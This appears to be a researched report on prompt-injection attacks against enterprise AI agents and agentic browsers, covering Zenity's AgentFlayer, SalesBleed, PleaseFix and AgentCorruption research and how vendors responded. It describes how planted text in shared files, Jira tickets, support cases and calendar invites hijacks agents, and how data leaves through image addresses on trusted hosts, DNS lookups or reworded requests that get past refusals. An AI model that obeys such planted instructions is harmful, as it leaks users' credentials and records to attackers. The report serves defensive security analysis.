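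Microsoft and Zenity disagree less about the remedy than Zenity's criticism implies. Microsoft advises builders not to let the model choose who receives an email, and to restrict messages to approved domains or fixed recipients. Either restriction would probably have stopped the theft from the replica. Microsoft's classifier is less reliable than these restrictions, but it is on by default. Someone at the customer's company has to set up the restrictions, either a builder like Jill or an administrator who knows what the builders have made.

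### Microsoft's list and Tenable's test

Microsoft gave this advice in its February 2026 article, which listed ten common mistakes that its security researchers had seen in customers' agents. Four of them closely match risks from Bargury's talk 18 months earlier: sharing agents too widely, not requiring a login, using the builder's credentials and storing passwords in an agent. The article also listed problems that develop as companies accumulate agents, such as unused agents and agents whose owners have left. It had no separate entry for untrustworthy or overly broad knowledge sources, which were prominent in Bargury's talk.

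The list is good evidence that unsafe settings persisted after Microsoft improved the defaults, since Microsoft had little reason to exaggerate the problem in its own product. Microsoft gave no figures for how common each mistake was. It called all ten "misconfigurations", which puts most of the responsibility on customers. For data theft by email this is only partly fair, because Microsoft had rated the flaw Zenity demonstrated as critical and fixed it in Copilot Studio itself.

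Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how permissions can fail even when a builder tries to be careful. Tenable, which sells security software for AI systems, built a travel agent with invented customers and card numbers. The agent could book trips and look up or change reservations. Tenable gave it restrictive instructions, and it initially refused to reveal its tools, but it listed them when Tenable reworded the request based on a known prompt injection. This was about eight months after Microsoft's fix for the replica attack. Tenable typed the request into a chat instead of emailing it, so it did not test the fix directly, but the result supports Zenity's point about rewording.

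The most serious failure did not require a prompt injection. Tenable had chosen a tool that retrieved one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers from seeing several records. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent used the tool once for each number and returned three customers' card details. Nothing checked whether the reservations belonged to the person asking. The agent's permission to edit reservations also covered the price, so the researchers got it to cut a trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

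A classifier that looks for malicious wording would be unlikely to block a polite request for three reservations. The tool would have to return only the logged-in customer's reservations to prevent the leak, and refuse changes to the price to prevent the free trip.

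## Attacks on other companies' agents and the vendors' responses

Agents built by other companies also handle private data alongside text from strangers. At Black Hat in August 2025, a year after the Copilot talks, Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor, Salesforce Einstein and Google's Gemini, as well as Microsoft's two Copilot products. In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Willison called the Cursor case a "classic lethal trifecta attack". Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The Salesforce case showed that an agent that can change records may do serious harm even if it can't send information out.

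Zenity labelled most of the attacks "0click", but it used two definitions. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter sent that month, Bargury wrote that a one-click attack needs the user to do one ill-advised thing, such as clicking a link, while a zero-click attack leaves the user with "nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". Zenity Labs' overview of the research defined the term as "no user interaction". The theft from the replica of McKinsey's agent met both definitions. The attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and Einstein all required the victim to ask the agent for something.

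### ChatGPT and the shared document

OpenAI had recently added connectors to ChatGPT, which let it search a user's accounts with other services, such as Google Drive. Zenity's attacker wrote a document containing instructions for ChatGPT and shared it to the victim's Drive, which required only the victim's email address. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) says the victim then asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, whereas in Zenity Labs' technical account the victim uploaded the document and asked for a summary of it.

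ChatGPT instead searched the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. It put the keys into the address of an image, the method that Rehberger had described. OpenAI had prepared for this by having the program check whether an image's address was safe before showing the image, and the check stopped Zenity's first attempt.

However, the check accepted images on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where anyone can rent space and log every request for a file. Zenity moved its image there and read the keys in the log. The check was a hard boundary, since nothing in the document could override it, but it failed because it allowed the whole hosting service, including the space the attacker had rented.

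The victim clicked no link and approved nothing, so "zero-click" is literally correct, but they had to get ChatGPT to read the document. TechSpot overstated the attack in reporting that the attacker would receive the keys the next time the victim used ChatGPT, because an unrelated question would not make ChatGPT read the document. The upload version also fits Bargury's definition badly, because a user can decline to upload a stranger's file but may not know that somebody has shared one to their Drive.

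Zenity also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. In one demonstration, ChatGPT later recommended a malicious software library to a victim who asked for code. The instructions could harm the victim long after the original document was gone.

OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 and blocked the attack. In September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported another way to make ChatGPT leak data from connected services, including Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI fixed that flaw in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

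Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, was unsurprised by Zenity's attack. He called it "a subset of the same EchoLeak primitives" in a comment for Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*, which CISO2CISO republished. Ravia had an interest in stressing that Aim came first, but the comparison is fair because both attacks fed an outsider's text to a model that could search private files, then sent data out through a route the vendor had left open.

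### Cursor and the support ticket

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can connect it to Jira, a program for tracking bugs and other tasks, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. Some companies automatically turn emails to customer support into Jira tickets, so a stranger can create a ticket by sending an email. Bargury's team found hundreds of email addresses that worked this way.

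In Zenity Labs' first test, a developer asked Cursor for help with a planted ticket that contained instructions to find API keys in the project's code. Cursor refused, citing good security practice. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor found a login token and leaked it. The second test targeted dummy Amazon cloud credentials stored elsewhere on the developer's computer. Cursor's protection for files outside the project was on, but it did not stop the agent from reading them. Cursor rejected several attempts before one worked.

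Cursor then prepared to send the credentials to an outside website, but waited for approval because the researcher had switched off auto-run mode, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. With auto-run off, a developer has a chance to notice the strange request and refuse it. With it on, the developer only has to ask Cursor to deal with the ticket, which is the purpose of connecting it to Jira. Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every step is exhausting, but gives no figures. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* wrongly described the attack as working "without any user action", since the developer has to ask Cursor to deal with the ticket in either mode.

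Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025, and Cursor replied three days later that it was "a known issue". Cursor advised users to review each MCP connection, use only those that access trusted content, and keep sensitive files out of the agent's reach. The advice about trusted content is difficult to apply to Jira, because a company may have good reason to trust Jira and everyone who works in it but forget that customers' emails end up there too.

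The weakness persisted and also affected agents other than Cursor. In June 2026, the security company Tenet planted false reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. The attack began when a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors. Tenet hijacked Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a success rate of 85%, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*.

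### Salesforce Einstein and the follow-up question

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Einstein is its assistant for employees who use those records. When Einstein looked up records, ordinary code displayed the results without passing them through the model, a safeguard that ChatGPT and Cursor lacked. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* credits Salesforce for this design, which sacrificed some usefulness for security.

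The safeguard had a gap because the results stayed in the conversation, where the model could read them once the employee asked another question. Zenity's researchers therefore planted instructions in customer support cases, which outsiders could submit by email or through a public web form. Only a case's subject line reached the model, and Salesforce limited subject lines to 255 characters, so the researchers spread the instructions over four cases. The employee might never see the planted cases because Einstein displayed only the first three results.

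The employee asked for a list of open cases and then asked what the first one was about. Einstein responded by overwriting the email addresses of the company's customer contacts. Bargury's version sent all further correspondence through the attacker's mail server. The Decoder reported that the replacement addresses encoded the original ones, so the attacker could tell where each message was supposed to go. An attacker who forwarded the messages might have gone unnoticed for some time.

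Both questions were ordinary, and the employee could not have known that the second was dangerous. Of the three attacks, this one most convincingly meets Bargury's definition of zero-click. But it worked only if the company had let Einstein update contacts. Einstein could not do this by default, although an administrator could enable it with two clicks.

Zenity and Salesforce disagree about whether the problem was fixed. Salesforce first told Zenity that its engineers already knew about the problem, declined to say when they would fix it and closed the case. It later told SecurityWeek (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*) that it had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025, almost a month before the talk. Zenity wrote in its article that the attack "still works", but did not say when it last tested it. The two statements can both be true only if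 that test was before 11 July.

### SalesBleed

Zenity returned to Salesforce in 2026 with an attack on Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents. Another security company, Noma Security, had already reported an Agentforce flaw called ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) described it as critical, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The attacker submitted instructions through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that copies enquiries from a public contact form into a company's customer records. An Agentforce agent that later read the enquiry could leak other records.

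Salesforce responded in September 2025 by replacing any web address in an agent's answer with a placeholder unless the address was on a list of trusted ones. PromptArmor, another AI security company, explains that this stops the browser from making the request that would send the data out.

SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, used the same kind of form to take company names and the sizes of sales deals. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it got past the list of trusted addresses by using the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of website names. A computer normally looks up a site's name before contacting the site, and the lookup can reach a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker can therefore receive data included in the name even if no page or image loads.

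SalesBleed used the same public form as ForcedLeak to get in, but a new method to extract data. It was less like Zenity's own attack on Einstein, which also began with a public form but changed records instead of stealing them. Zenity reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce blocked the new extraction method on 18 August. Poireault does not report any change to how Agentforce treats instructions inside a customer record, so a third extraction method could make the same form dangerous again.

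Poireault wrote that SalesBleed needed no interaction from the victim, because the agent read the planted record "as part of normal business operations". This is accurate if a company has set its agent to process each enquiry automatically, but if an employee has to ask the agent about new enquiries, the victim does about as much as in the Einstein attack. A second SalesBleed article, listed in Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, covers how Agentforce can be used in Slack, a workplace chat program, to impersonate people in phishing messages.

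### Browsers that act for their users

An ordinary browser enforces the same-origin policy, one of the web's oldest hard boundaries, which stops one website from reading what a person has open on another. An agentic browser has an AI agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, including on sites where the user is logged in. The same-origin policy gives little protection because the agent can read a stranger's text on one site and then act on another, as the user could.

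Zenity (2026) named attacks of this kind PleaseFix on 3 March 2026, with two demonstrations on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Both started with a calendar invitation from the attacker. In the first, which Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes, Comet read files on the user's computer and sent them out. In the second, it used the browser extension of the password manager 1Password to extract stored passwords or take over the account.

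Zenity called the second attack zero-click because a single invitation was enough, though it acknowledged that the user first had to ask Comet to handle the meeting. The 1Password extension also had to be installed and unlocked. Zenity stressed that the attack did not exploit a software bug. Comet treated the attacker's aims as part of the user's request and then did things it was designed to do.

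Zenity notified Perplexity of the file theft on 22 October 2025 and of the 1Password attack on 3 November, according to Particle's *Zenity Labs Details ‘PleaseFix’ Flaws in Agentic Browsers*. Channel Insider's *Zenity Labs Discloses Critical Exploits in Agentic Browsers* reported that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in Comet before Zenity published its findings, and that 1Password attributed the problem to Perplexity's browser. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* (2026) adds that the changes included hard boundaries. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) says that default settings left some exposure, but that summary is AI-generated and does not name the settings.

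At Black Hat in August 2026, Bargury and his colleague Stav Cohen extended PleaseFix to other browsers. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge alongside Comet. In the attack on Atlas, one comment planted on X caused the browser to send phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and place an Amazon order on the victim's card. Against Claude in Chrome, the researchers achieved a full account takeover. Zenity wrote that PleaseFix affected every major agentic browser its team tested, which does not mean that every browser allowed every kind of harm.

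A related project, AgentForger, attacked ChatGPT's agent builder. Zenity calls the technique "cross-site agent forgery", after an older web attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in.

### AgentCorruption and the default role

AgentCorruption examines what an attacker can do after hijacking one agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their own agents. Zenity's researchers began with a single message to a public agent, so the attack required no action from anyone at the company running it. The message got the agent to reach an internal Amazon service that gives software temporary credentials. The researchers could then use the agent's identity directly, without having to manipulate a model any further.

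Their next steps depended on the agent's role, Amazon's term for a set of permissions. The default role let them find and run other agents in the same region of Amazon's cloud, read and delete those agents' private conversations, and alter the chat history to take over a conversation. These were presumably all one customer's agents, since Amazon's roles belong to a customer's account. Zenity's title, which has one prompt collapsing "the entire cloud security model", therefore overstates the problem. The permissions were far too broad, but Amazon's system did enforce them.

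Zenity's central finding is much more credible because Unit 42, the research team at its competitor Palo Alto Networks, independently found a very similar problem. Amazon offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and creates its role automatically. Unit 42 found that these roles gave access to the whole account instead of only the resources one agent needed, and named the result "Agent God Mode". According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, any agent with such a role could read and poison every other agent's memory.

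SecureW2, which sells identity security, concludes that the remedy is narrower permissions rather than a patch. Cloud engineers have long known how to write such permissions, but this remedy leaves the work to customers, many of whom probably chose the toolkit to avoid it.

### How the vendors responded

Vendors and researchers do not always mean the same thing by "fixed". Bargury marked the ChatGPT problem as fixed because the specific injection his team had used no longer worked. Google made a broader claim about Gemini, which Zenity had used to give a user false bank details and a phishing link, as it had with Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. Google told SecurityWeek that it had deployed "layered defenses that fix this type of issue". Zenity had listed its report to Google as closed and said that vendors had declined to fix any of the problems except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio.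 It also said that its 2024 phishing attack still worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Google added that criminals rarely used prompt injection. That was reasonable in August 2025, when Zenity's evidence consisted of demonstrations. A year later, Zenity reported an active campaign in which criminals copied legitimate "skills" (packages of instructions that extend an agent) and later added commands to steal passwords and keys. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs, though Zenity did not say how many users lost anything. Vercel, which ran the skills registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours.

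In its summary of the 2026 browser research, Zenity wrote that some vendors patched quickly and others considered the behaviour intended, but it did not say which vendors responded in which way. The summary therefore does not show how Anthropic responded to the attack on Claude in Chrome. Zenity's published summaries of AgentCorruption do not include a reply from Amazon.

| Company | Attack | Outcome | Whose account |
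|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AgentFlayer on ChatGPT | Fixed by August 2025 | Zenity's, in *Pwn the Enterprise*; TechSpot also reported new protections |
| Salesforce | AgentFlayer on Einstein | Disputed; Salesforce dates its fix to 11 July 2025 | Salesforce's statement to SecurityWeek; Zenity Labs wrote that the attack still worked |
| Salesforce | SalesBleed | Fixed on 18 August 2026 | Poireault, reporting Zenity's research |
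| Google | AgentFlayer on Gemini | Disputed; Google announced a fix in August 2025 | Google's statement to SecurityWeek; Zenity said Google had declined to fix it |
| Cursor | AgentFlayer through Jira | Treated as the customer's responsibility, 30 June 2025 | Cursor's reply, quoted by Zenity Labs |
| Perplexity | PleaseFix on Comet | Fixed before 3 March 2026, perhaps only partly | Channel Insider; the OECD entry mentions remaining exposure |
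| Anthropic | PleaseFix on Claude in Chrome | Unclear as of August 2026 | Only Zenity's general remark about vendors |
| Amazon | AgentCorruption | Apparently left to customers; no dated response | SecureW2, on Unit 42's similar finding |
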